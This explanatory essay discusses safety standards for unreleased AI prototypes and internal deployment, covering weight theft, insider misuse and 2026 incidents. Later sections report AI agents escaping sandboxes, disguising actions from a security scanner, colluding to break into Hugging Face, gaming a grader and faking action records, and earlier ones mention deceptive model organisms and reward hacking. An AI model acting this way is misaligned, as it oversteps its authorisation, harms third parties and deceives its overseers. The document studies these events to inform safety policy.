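# Safety standards for unreleased AI research prototypes, and whether prototypes set precedents

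## What a research prototype is, and when it counts as deployed

An AI research prototype is a system that a developer builds to test an idea or measure a capability and has not offered as a product. AI companies build many systems that the public never sees. Some are small and last a week. Others are frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and employees may rely on them daily before anyone outside the company has tried them.

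Some prototypes could never become products. In July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described one at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, was working on a variant of Claude that would deceive its users on purpose. It would have an ordinary public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. Most of the argument about prototypes concerns a less clear-cut kind, the early version of a model that a company hopes to sell and that is useful long before it is finished.

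The argument is about safeguards, which are measures that reduce the chance or severity of harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, limiting who has access, isolating the model from networks and monitoring what it does. Safeguards take time and money, and they sometimes get in the way of the work. Some argue that undeployed prototypes need only lighter safeguards because the public cannot use them. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies can accept more risk in return for better performance when they use models internally, because they control the environment and the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers. Frontier developers often run "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request because they have had no refusal training.

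OpenAI included a form of this view in its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with the model afterwards.

Critics of the lighter standard object that prototypes can do harm before release and that they set precedents. A precedent is an earlier choice that makes the same choice more likely later, because people reuse its results, imitate it or cite it as a justification. On this argument, a developer that leaves a safeguard off a prototype underestimates the risk, because it counts only the risk of that one system and leaves out the risk from later systems whose developers reuse the design or the excuse. *What Should Frontier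 AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions a possible example of citing a precedent. If companies publish how they govern their internal models, a developer could cite a competitor's weaker rules as a reason not to improve its own.

Someone can think a particular prototype is harmless and still object to exempting it because the exemption will outlast it, or think prototypes are dangerous but precedents have little influence. The case for lighter measures depends on how much staying unreleased reduces exposure to harm. The precedent argument depends on whether the treatment of a prototype changes developers' later decisions. Both depend on what people mean by "undeployed", which is hard to define.

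### One model from training to release

Take an invented model, Larch, at a company with a thousand employees.

Larch begins as a training run. The run produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Later in training, during reinforcement learning, Larch attempts tasks and earns rewards for passing them. Many tasks involve tools, so Larch is already writing and running code, though only as an exercise. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a given activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls that standard aspirational and concedes that it is hard to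 be as rigorous about AI models as about aviation or nuclear power.

The next stage is isolated testing, in which a small team runs Larch in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, to test whether it can break into computers or help with dangerous biology. The team may use a helpful-only version, since refusals would hide what the model can do.

Then an engineer asks Larch to fix a bug in the company's real code. This is internal deployment, the use of a system for real work inside the organisation that built it. A week later forty engineers are doing the same, and by the end of the month Larch is launching training runs for its successor. Nobody decided to deploy it. Kwon and Casper regard this as a basic difficulty for oversight, because a company can go from experimenting with a model to relying on it without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. Teams can also adapt copies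 of one tested system to different purposes along the way. A company can choose to create a checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues report that, before wide internal deployment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment, that is, whether it behaves as its developers intend.

The company then gives selected outsiders access to Larch. This begins external deployment in the broad sense of making a system available to customers, partners or the public. The outsiders might be safety evaluators, vetted customers, or academics who receive Larch through a research release, in which a developer publishes a model or gives access to it for study and not as a product. According to Vox, the first version of Claude was open only to users Anthropic had approved.

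Some weeks later Larch appears on a public website under the label "experimental". Finally the company puts it on general release, with a price list and a system card, which is the developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. Some developers call this a model card. If the company widened access in deliberate steps, and left time between them to look for harm, it carried out a staged release.

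Real models do not always follow this order. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its systems. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so outsiders will be involved at what was Larch's first stage. One underlying model can also be at more than one stage at the same time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November 2026 and on the same day gave verified organisations Claude Mythos 5.2, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Whether "the model" is public therefore depends on which configuration the speaker means.

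"Undeployed" could describe Larch in training, in the sandbox or in daily use by a thousand employees. The risks differ a good deal between these situations, so an argument that is sound for the sandbox may fail for daily use. People also use such terms for models that outsiders can access. ITPro refers to OpenAI's "internal models" in an article that reports outsiders' access to them, and Apollo Research, another of the four organisations, will work with some models that OpenAI has not released. A company can even describe a public "experimental" version as research that has not launched, though anyone with a browser can use it. State laws do not settle ordinary usage. California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party, as Kwon and Casper note, yet both states also put some duties on internal use.

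Researchers also disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and Kwon and Casper use much the same definition. Charnock and colleagues object to "exclusively". They count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not customers can also buy it. They prefer the term "unreleased models" for models that only the developer can use.

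Their objection seems right. On the exclusive definition, Larch's internal deployment ends on the day of its public release, even though the engineers keep using it for the same work with the same permissions. But as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, outsiders find it especially hard to assess what the newest unreleased models can do, and therefore how much damage a thief could cause with them.

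### Users, connections and weights

Someone who asks whether a model is deployed may want to know who can use it, what it is connected to, or whether anyone could copy its weights. These questions need separate answers, and the answers for Larch follow.

| Stage | Who can use Larch | What Larch is connected to | Who could copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The training team | Practice tasks and tools in a closed environment | Insiders and thieves |
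| Isolated testing | A small test team | A sandbox | Insiders and thieves |
| Use by staff | Most employees | Company code, messages, the internet, training runs | Insiders and thieves |
| Selected outsiders | Evaluators, vetted customers | Whatever the agreement allows | Insiders and thieves, plus any partner that receives a copy |
| Public "experimental" version | Anyone | Tools behind the company's own interface | Insiders and thieves |
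| General release | Anyone | Customers' own systems as well | Insiders and thieves, or everyone if the company publishes the weights |

Only the number of users grows more or less steadily from top to bottom. Most people are thinking of that number when they call a model undeployed, and it matters most for misuse by strangers. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, accepts in its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that checks before release make sense to the extent that the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption. It objects to treating a model as completely safe until it is released.

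A model's connections to other systems can be deepest in the middle of its life, when employees use it. Kwon and Casper observe that a customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, while an internal research system may be able to do that and also start training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of that document, explains that the risk rises at the second stage because staff can let the model use the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. After general release, customers attach the model to their own email and databases, which creates far more connections, though each may be shallower than an engineer's.

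A configuration mistake can also open a closed environment. IT之家 reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model still in training got limited internet access through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The model was clearly undeployed by the usual test of who could use it.

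Release hardly changes the risk that a model's weights will be stolen. The weights exist from training onwards, and a thief who copies them can run the model without permission and try to strip out its refusals. General release need not increase this risk, because customers can use a model without being able to download it. Every model on TecAdmin's list of eight releases from November 2026 is available only through the developer's interface. Keeping a model unreleased may not reduce the risk either. METR points out that a company can end customer misuse by withdrawing public access, and can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but stopping a training run does not remove the risk of theft. The trained weights remain at risk for as long as they exist, unless security is strong. METR grants that secrecy gives some protection, since thieves may not go after a model they have never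 heard of.

A developer that doesn't release a prototype has a direct reason to use lighter safeguards against misuse by the public. But it needs another argument to weaken the prototype's isolation or the protection of its weights, for instance that the prototype is too weak to do serious damage.

### Models that stay inside

This mattered little while companies released their best models soon after finishing them. Stix and colleagues argued in April 2025 that this period was ending. They expected the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that built them, and thought a growing number might never be used anywhere else. They saw a commercial motive, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers, the scarcest labour these companies employ, may be worth more to its developer used internally than sold to competitors.

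Later events support part of the forecast. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, and reported an average productivity gain of fourfold. Charnock and colleagues cite these figures, which rest on the company's own account. Safety has also become a second reason for holding models back. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, according to the Brazilian report *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026).

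On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to continue training new ones. It cited more than two dozen anonymous people familiar with the discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* repeats the report and includes an Anthropic spokesperson's remark that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. However, Exame notes that neither company has announced a general halt to releases, and that OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale a week earlier.

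Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had already publicly presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of one of the unreleased systems, a research version of Claude. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, which maintain proof-checking software, said they had verified the proof. Exame points out that this is evidence that the proof is correct, not that the model is safe.

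Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions a middle option under consideration, in which the companies would offer access through business, scientific and mathematical applications but withhold the models' full capabilities from the public. Under that plan, a model could have paying customers without ever moving past the stage of access by selected outsiders, and people would probably still call it unreleased.

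## The case for lighter safety measures on prototypes

The case for lighter measures draws on five claims. A prototype has few users, and the developer knows who they are. The developer can withdraw it easily. Most prototypes never become products, so full safeguards on every one would waste time and money. Researchers have to study models without safeguards to learn what the models can do. Strict requirements would burden universities and small companies most. Different people make these claims, and some of them oppose lighter measures. METR, for example, accepts part of the reasoning about users and withdrawal but wants strong protection for powerful models long before release.

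Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the case its broadest support. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the invention of AI methods from the building of products, and both from the slow adoption of those products by people and firms. They think benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", and that regulators are right to concentrate on use, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. They also doubt that safeguards inside a model can do much against misuse. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or phishing, so they would put the main defences in email filters, browsers and staff training.

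If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a developer that leaves refusal training off a prototype gives up little. But they do not draw that conclusion or say that prototypes need lighter safeguards, and they count the theft of a company's model weights among the shocks that society should prepare for. Their definitions also leave less room to exempt prototypes than the word "development" suggests. They define adoption to include a team's or firm's decision to use a technology, so by their definition the thousand employees who work with Larch, the invented model from the previous section, have already adopted it.

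### Few users, and known ones

Millions of strangers may use a public model, and a few of them will want to do harm. The users of an internal model are employees, whom the company has interviewed, can identify in its logs and can dismiss.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, partly supports the case for lighter safety measures on prototypes. It lists the number of users as one source of large-scale risk and treats risk as increasing with a model's reach. But it also treats risk as increasing with a model's capabilities, which are the same whether or not the model is released.

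Developers also apply this reasoning to selected customers. Anthropic lifted safeguards on Claude Mythos 5, and later on Mythos 5.2, only for a limited group.

Known users can still do harm. The Commission's definition of insider threats covers disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies who get hired, as well as AI models that copy their own weights out of storage. Kwon and Casper point out that staff can sometimes rewrite an internal system's standing instructions or change which tools it uses, so one employee could make it do harm, deliberately or through a badly written prompt. METR also objects that society probably does not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful systems. A small staff means fewer opportunities for misuse, but each user may be able to do more damage than a customer could.

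### Withdrawing and discarding prototypes

A developer that finds a fault in an internal model can switch it off the same day, because no customers depend on it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems are free of the market pressures that lead companies to keep public versions stable. They see this as a problem for oversight, because a system may change faster than anyone assesses it, but the same freedom also lets a developer roll back a bad version quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations in general to withdraw faulty systems early. They write that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible started stealing, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

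Withdrawal works only if someone notices the fault in time. The Commission's Code treats a risk as worse if the harm could arrive faster than anyone can respond or could be impossible to reverse. A developer that relies on withdrawal therefore needs good monitoring. If it drops monitoring too, reasoning that it can always switch the model off, it may not find out that it should. Withdrawal also becomes more disruptive as employees depend more on a model. Stopping Larch in its first week would inconvenience one engineer, but stopping it at the end of the month would halt the training runs for its successor.

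Some figures support the claim that most prototypes lead nowhere, though they measure spending, not the number of prototypes. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' spending on research computing went into the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models that were never released. The estimates have wide error ranges and cover only three companies, but they fit what developers describe. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas calls such experiments essential before a company commits to a long and costly run.

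Testing every experiment thoroughly would be slow. Under the Commission's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. A developer that evaluated 100 experimental models one after another, at 20 business days each, would need 2,000 business days, or about eight years.

But a plan to discard a prototype makes safeguards wasteful only if their benefits come after release, as with refusals that work in forty languages or instructions for customers. The model could still damage a server before its developer deletes it. A better reason to apply lighter measures to most experiments is that the models are too weak to do much harm. The Code makes a similar allowance by letting a developer skip independent outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been fully assessed. The developer must foresee no materially different way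 for the new model to cause harm, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests, and there must be no known difference between the two that would materially raise the risk. These conditions are the same whether or not the developer plans to release the model. A small experimental model could often meet them, but Larch would not if it outscored its assessed predecessors.

### Studying a model without its safeguards

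The need for research is the strongest part of the case, because safeguards can prevent the research a prototype was built for. Suppose evaluators ask Larch how to grow a dangerous virus, and it refuses. They still don't know whether it has the answer, so they cannot say what would happen if a user got around the refusal or someone stole the model and trained the refusal away.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for testing a model before the developer adds safeguards, to measure what it can do, and again afterwards, to see whether the safeguards hold under attack. The accompanying paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), surveyed companies' safety reports and found that they rarely contained results from both.

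Anthropic's July 2026 account of Claude Opus 5, for example, describes a test of whether the model could run a political influence campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused, which left open how well it might have done. The helpful-only version attempted the task and fell well short of the necessary skill, which was evidence that the model lacked the capability.

Studies with human participants raise the same problem. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. An ordinary Claude would have refused many of the second group's requests, so the comparison would not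 have shown how much the model could help.

Governments and outside evaluators also test models with reduced safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remain unreleased. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, developers frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards. The Commission's Code asks developers to give evaluation teams the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only version if one exists.

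A helpful-only model is trained to answer every request, so it cannot meet product standards that require it to refuse dangerous ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by filtering safety-related questions and refusals out of the training data and then rewarding the model for answering every query. It scored 7% on the paper's measure of misalignment, because of a few narrow failings such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. No company should sell such a model, but the researchers needed it to test whether refusal training protects against emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples in one narrow area produces bad behaviour in many others. They found that refusal training made no meaningful difference.

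Some researchers go further and deliberately build faults into a model. Hubinger's version of Claude with a secret paperclip goal is an example. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and flies used in biology. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used models with known faults to test a technique that is becoming a standard part of late-stage training. The technique suppressed reward hacking, in which a model games tests it is supposed to pass honestly, but worsened sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The researchers needed models that already had these faults to discover this, so a rule that every model must behave well before anyone may run it would have prevented the experiment.

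However, removing refusals can also change a model's other behavior. Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, presented a helpful-only variant of popular models whose weights anyone can download. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that Jinx was often severely misaligned on a standard set of eight questions, recommending crimes and expressing a wish for world domination. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 showed misalignment much less often, generally by expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Even that could be very dangerous in a far more capable model. A helpful-only version may therefore be an imperfect guide to the finished product's capabilities and conduct, and it may need closer supervision.

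OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. OpenAI reports 0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The first result is a good reason to run such tests without safeguards, which might have hidden the tendency, and to run them in a sealed environment.

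Research of this kind does not require loose access. According to the GPT-5 entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), an outside evaluator could use a helpful-only or base version of OpenAI's model through an interface, which does not require the developer to share the weights. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. Under the Commission's Code, developers should likewise consider the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access and protect the evaluations accordingly.

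### Universities and small companies

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small budget. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024. Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million over a year. If a full safety evaluation cost a hypothetical $1 million, it would take 0.02% of OpenAI's budget and 0.7% of MiniMax's. A university laboratory with $2 million for computing would spend half of it on the evaluation.

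Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as requiring licences to build certain models, partly because only researchers at a few companies would then have the deep access that safety research requires. Zhao and Dong similarly object that leading companies widely use helpful-only models to look for weaknesses in their own systems but do not make these models available to outside researchers. Both pairs argue for wider access, but neither asks for an exemption for prototypes.

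A size or capability threshold would solve most of the problem for small groups. The European Commission describes the safety and security chapter of its Code as relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. Smaller companies among them can ask the EU's AI Office for support with outside evaluations. A doctoral student who trains a modest model to study deception falls outside the chapter, and some laws also exempt scientific research. Hardship is a good reason to spare small groups, but it doesn't justify lighter measures for the prototypes of a frontier company with a budget of billions.

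### A worked example

Some invented numbers for Larch show how much the argument from low exposure achieves. The expected harm, meaning the average loss one should anticipate over a year, has three parts:

Expected harm = (user sessions × chance of harm × loss) + (chance of theft × loss) + (agent runs × chance of an unauthorised act × loss)

The first part covers people who use Larch to do harm, and the second covers thieves who copy its weights. The third covers unauthorised acts during agent runs. An agent run is a task that Larch carries out for the company's own staff, using tools and working with some independence. An unauthorised act is anything Larch does during a run that nobody permitted. One unit of loss is the damage from a typical harmful session. A theft counts as 100 units because the thief can use the model without limit.

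| Source of harm | Released | Unreleased |
|---|---|---|
| User sessions | 10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 1 = 10 | 1,000 × 0.000001 × 1 = 0.001 |
| Theft of weights | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
| Agent runs | 30,000 × 0.0001 × 1 = 3 | 30,000 × 0.0001 × 1 = 3 |
| Total | 14 | about 4 |

The company avoids about 70% of the expected harm by withholding Larch, a large reduction that supporters of lighter measures are right to stress. But the entire reduction comes from the first row. The company's servers still hold the same weights, and its engineers still give Larch the same tasks.

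Refusal training is less valuable if the public can't use Larch, but security and monitoring are just as valuable. Suppose refusal training prevents nine in ten harmful sessions. It saves 9 units if Larch is public and 0.0009 if it is not, so a company could reasonably decide that refusals aren't worthwhile in its own offices. Better security that halves the chance of theft saves 0.5 units in either case, and better monitoring that halves the chance of an unauthorised act saves 1.5.

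The first row is also fairly robust. Employees may have a helpful-only version and wide permissions, so one of their sessions might be more dangerous than a customer's. If the chance of harm were a hundred times higher and the loss ten times greater, the unreleased figure would rise from 0.001 to 1. Bringing it back to 10 would take a combined increase of ten-thousandfold. An increase that large is conceivable for systems powerful enough that one employee could cause a catastrophe, and the small number of users would then be little reassurance.

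This simplified example leaves out the agents that customers would run after release, and it assumes that thieves are as interested in a secret model as in a public one. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the probabilities themselves. They argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there is no useful set of past cases to count and no precise model to calculate from. The figures of 4 and 14 for Larch's risk are illustrations, not estimates. With other numbers, reducing user sessions would still shrink the first term and leave the other two unchanged. How large those two are in reality has to be judged from the evidence about thefts and unauthorised acts.

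### Which safeguards a developer can relax

When only a small, vetted group uses a prototype, the developer can defend leaving out refusal training, content filters, and the rules and checks it would apply to anonymous customers. The developer can also put off testing how the model treats children or people in distress, as long as no such person will use it. It can even keep model organisms that would fail any test of good conduct, if it isolates them.

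The argument does not apply to securing the weights, isolating test environments, limiting what the model may do with company systems, or monitoring its actions. Developers' policies already separate weight security from deployment safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies prescribe both as models approach dangerous capabilities. A company can therefore ease one and keep the other.

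Model weights need protection while they are unreleased, because a company that has published them has nothing left to hide. The Commission's Code therefore directs its security measures at unreleased weights. Developers who sign it commit to keeping a register of every device that stores the weights and to encrypting them in storage and transit as appropriate. They also agree to check at least every six months who has access, to carry out background checks on staff who might obtain it, and to run models in sandboxes so that they cannot copy themselves out.

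Relaxing one safeguard can also increase the need for another. A thief who takes a helpful-only Larch has no refusals to remove. If a theft therefore caused 120 units of harm instead of 100, the expected harm would rise by 0.2 units, over two hundred times the harm that refusals would have prevented among the staff. The company might still leave out refusals because its researchers need a model that answers. But it should guard the helpful-only copies more closely than the ordinary ones, and restore the refusals before giving the model to people outside the company.

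## How an unreleased system can cause harm

A developer that leaves refusal training off a prototype still has to protect its weights and monitor what it does, because a prototype can hurt people before release. In January 2025, METR described three ways this can happen: someone can steal the weights, an employee can misuse the model, or the model can pursue goals that its developer did not intend. METR argues that testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the buyer, but a powerful model can also harm people who never use it. METR therefore compares such models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strong security measures during research, long before anyone puts the work to use.

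Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research in April 2025, were most concerned that AI systems could automate AI research and leave a few people, or the systems themselves, with great power. Such concerns were then mostly arguments about the future. By late 2026, developers and a government institute had documented several cases of models pursuing unintended goals, but there was much less evidence about theft, insider threats or the concentration of power.

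### Why internal versions have fewer restrictions

The version of a model that employees use often has fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version. Kwon and Casper's explanation is that a company can accept more risk from its own staff in return for better performance.

There are other reasons for the difference. Stix and colleagues point out that a company can use a model internally at any stage of its safety training, including before that training starts. The company also has less incentive to fix an internal system's faults, because they don't put off customers. And an internal model often needs wide permissions to be useful. Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, has to be able to read and change the company's code to repair it.

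Testing may also lag behind use. Stix and colleagues suspected that companies learn what an internal model can do partly by letting staff work with it, and so discover some faults only after something has gone wrong. They called their comparison speculative because companies had published so little. There is now at least one confirmed example, since OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not applied the safeguards on its public models to all of its internal evaluations.

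Kwon and Casper add that when several AI systems call on one another, the combination can behave in ways that no single system would. A developer that tests each system alone would miss this.

### Theft of model weights

Thieves may want a company's methods as well as its weights, because the methods would help them train their own model. METR notes that testing before release does little to prevent either kind of theft, since a thief can strike before the release.

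Stix and colleagues list foreign governments, terrorist groups and competitors as possible thieves of model weights. They also mention intruders who secretly run jobs on the company's own machines without stealing the weights. Developers acknowledge the danger, at least formally. By April 2025, 20 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to invest in protecting unreleased weights against both outsiders and insiders.

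It is unclear whether anyone has stolen the weights of a frontier model. METR names no case and argues from motive and opportunity. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and reached credentials stored there, which suggests that the opportunity can exist. OpenAI does not report that any weights left the company.

A lack of known thefts is weak evidence of safety. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company might not notice a theft, and if it did, it might prefer not to announce it. The 1% chance of theft in the earlier calculation for Larch could be far too high or far too low.

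### Misuse by insiders

An employee might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. The simplest way is to ask it for help with something harmful. Stix and colleagues also describe an employee who tampers with the next model's development by changing its training data or the metrics the company uses to evaluate it. Suppose an engineer adds examples to Larch's training data that teach it to favour that engineer's instructions. If Larch then generates training data for its successor, the successor may also learn to favour the engineer's instructions, even though the engineer never tampered with the successor directly.

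An employee could sometimes cause harm just by changing a model's standing instructions. Stix and colleagues mention an early 2025 episode with Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. For a time it was under instructions to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer seemed to confirm this. Grok 3 was public, so outsiders could question it and examine its answers. They can't do that with a model that only employees use.

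Secrecy can also make misuse more effective. METR gives the example of image generators without safeguards, which can produce extremely realistic pictures of any scene. People who don't know that such a tool exists have less reason to doubt the pictures, so whoever has the tool can fool them more easily.

None of the main incidents of 2026 involved misuse by insiders. OpenAI maintains that no human directed its agents' dangerous actions in July, and Anthropic blamed badly configured tests for its own incidents. The argument about insiders therefore still rests on what employees could do. Outsiders would have trouble detecting such misuse, so the lack of examples is only mildly reassuring.

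### AI that speeds up AI research

Stix and colleagues consider a slower danger that could affect many more people, in which a company uses its best internal model to help design the next one. The new model is a better researcher, so the company uses it to design the one after that, and each round depends less on human researchers. Kwon and Casper make a related point about accountability. Outsiders have a stake in internal use even if every released model is safe, because what a company does with its private models determines which public models will exist later, and when.

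If each AI model speeds up the development of the next, the public could fall further behind a company's internal models. Suppose a company takes six months to build each model and releases it six months after finishing it. That delay is realistic, since GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Each time the company finishes a model, it releases the previous one. Now suppose that each model cuts the time needed to build its successor by a fifth, so the first takes six months and the sixth takes about two. With the same release delay, the public has only the third model when the company finishes the sixth.

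Stix and colleagues fear two results. People could lose control of the research if the systems doing most of it were "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Or the company could suddenly go from employing hundreds of AI researchers to having the equivalent of tens of millions, gain enormous economic and political power before governments noticed, and weaken democratic institutions.

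The feedback may be weaker than this. If experiments need months of computing time, a model that writes code faster won't shorten them, and the time needed for each new model would level off. The productivity gains Anthropic has reported among its staff fit the first step of the argument but don't establish the later ones. None of the main incidents of 2026 involved a model that secretly steered its developer's research.

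### Goals that nobody intended

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to behave in ways its developer never wanted. If the model passes some of its tasks by cheating and the automatic grader doesn't detect it, the training rewards the cheating. OpenAI found this pattern when it reviewed a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for its July incident. Training reinforced the model's attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of its environment, and these attempts became more frequent during the run.

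In 2025, METR suggested that agents might sabotage AI research, copy their weights off the company's machines, or persuade or coerce people into helping them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes milder behaviour. OpenAI had given some staff access to an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points.

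In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post its results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's rules, which required entrants to submit their results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox's restrictions, where earlier models had given up, and then published its method. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a security scanner blocked it, it disguised what it was doing.

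OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. Nobody was harmed, and the other entrants benefited. Still, the episode shows a limit to the argument that internal models are easy to withdraw, because switching the model off couldn't take back what it had published.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It reported no serious evasion of safeguards in the several weeks after that. The usual tests before deployment had missed the original failures, and OpenAI concludes that developers need a period of limited, monitored use to find such problems. This partly supports those who want flexibility for prototypes, because a small group of employees encountered the failures before any customers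 did, although OpenAI caught them because it was monitoring the model.

### The Hugging Face breach

The largest incident of 2026 began on 8 July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model, to test their hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

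Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to put into production. It was neither a helpful-only model nor one built to have dangerous tendencies. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cybersecurity filters OpenAI had switched off for the test.

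The agents were trying to pass the test. Some ExploitGym exercises have no known solution, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to trick the automatic grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. The attack gained them nothing because, according to OpenAI, most already had the answers they needed, and the extra check they were trying to defeat did not exist in its version of the test.

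Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it to help the group. Others refused. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of actions. As far as the investigators could tell, these were all small trials. Agents that gave a reason for wanting to alter their records said they wanted to fool the grader, not people. This is strong evidence of unintended goals, but much weaker evidence of scheming against the company.

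The incident also counts against the claim that a developer can easily stop an internal model. Agents first gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May, while OpenAI was still training the models involved. One team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised connection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

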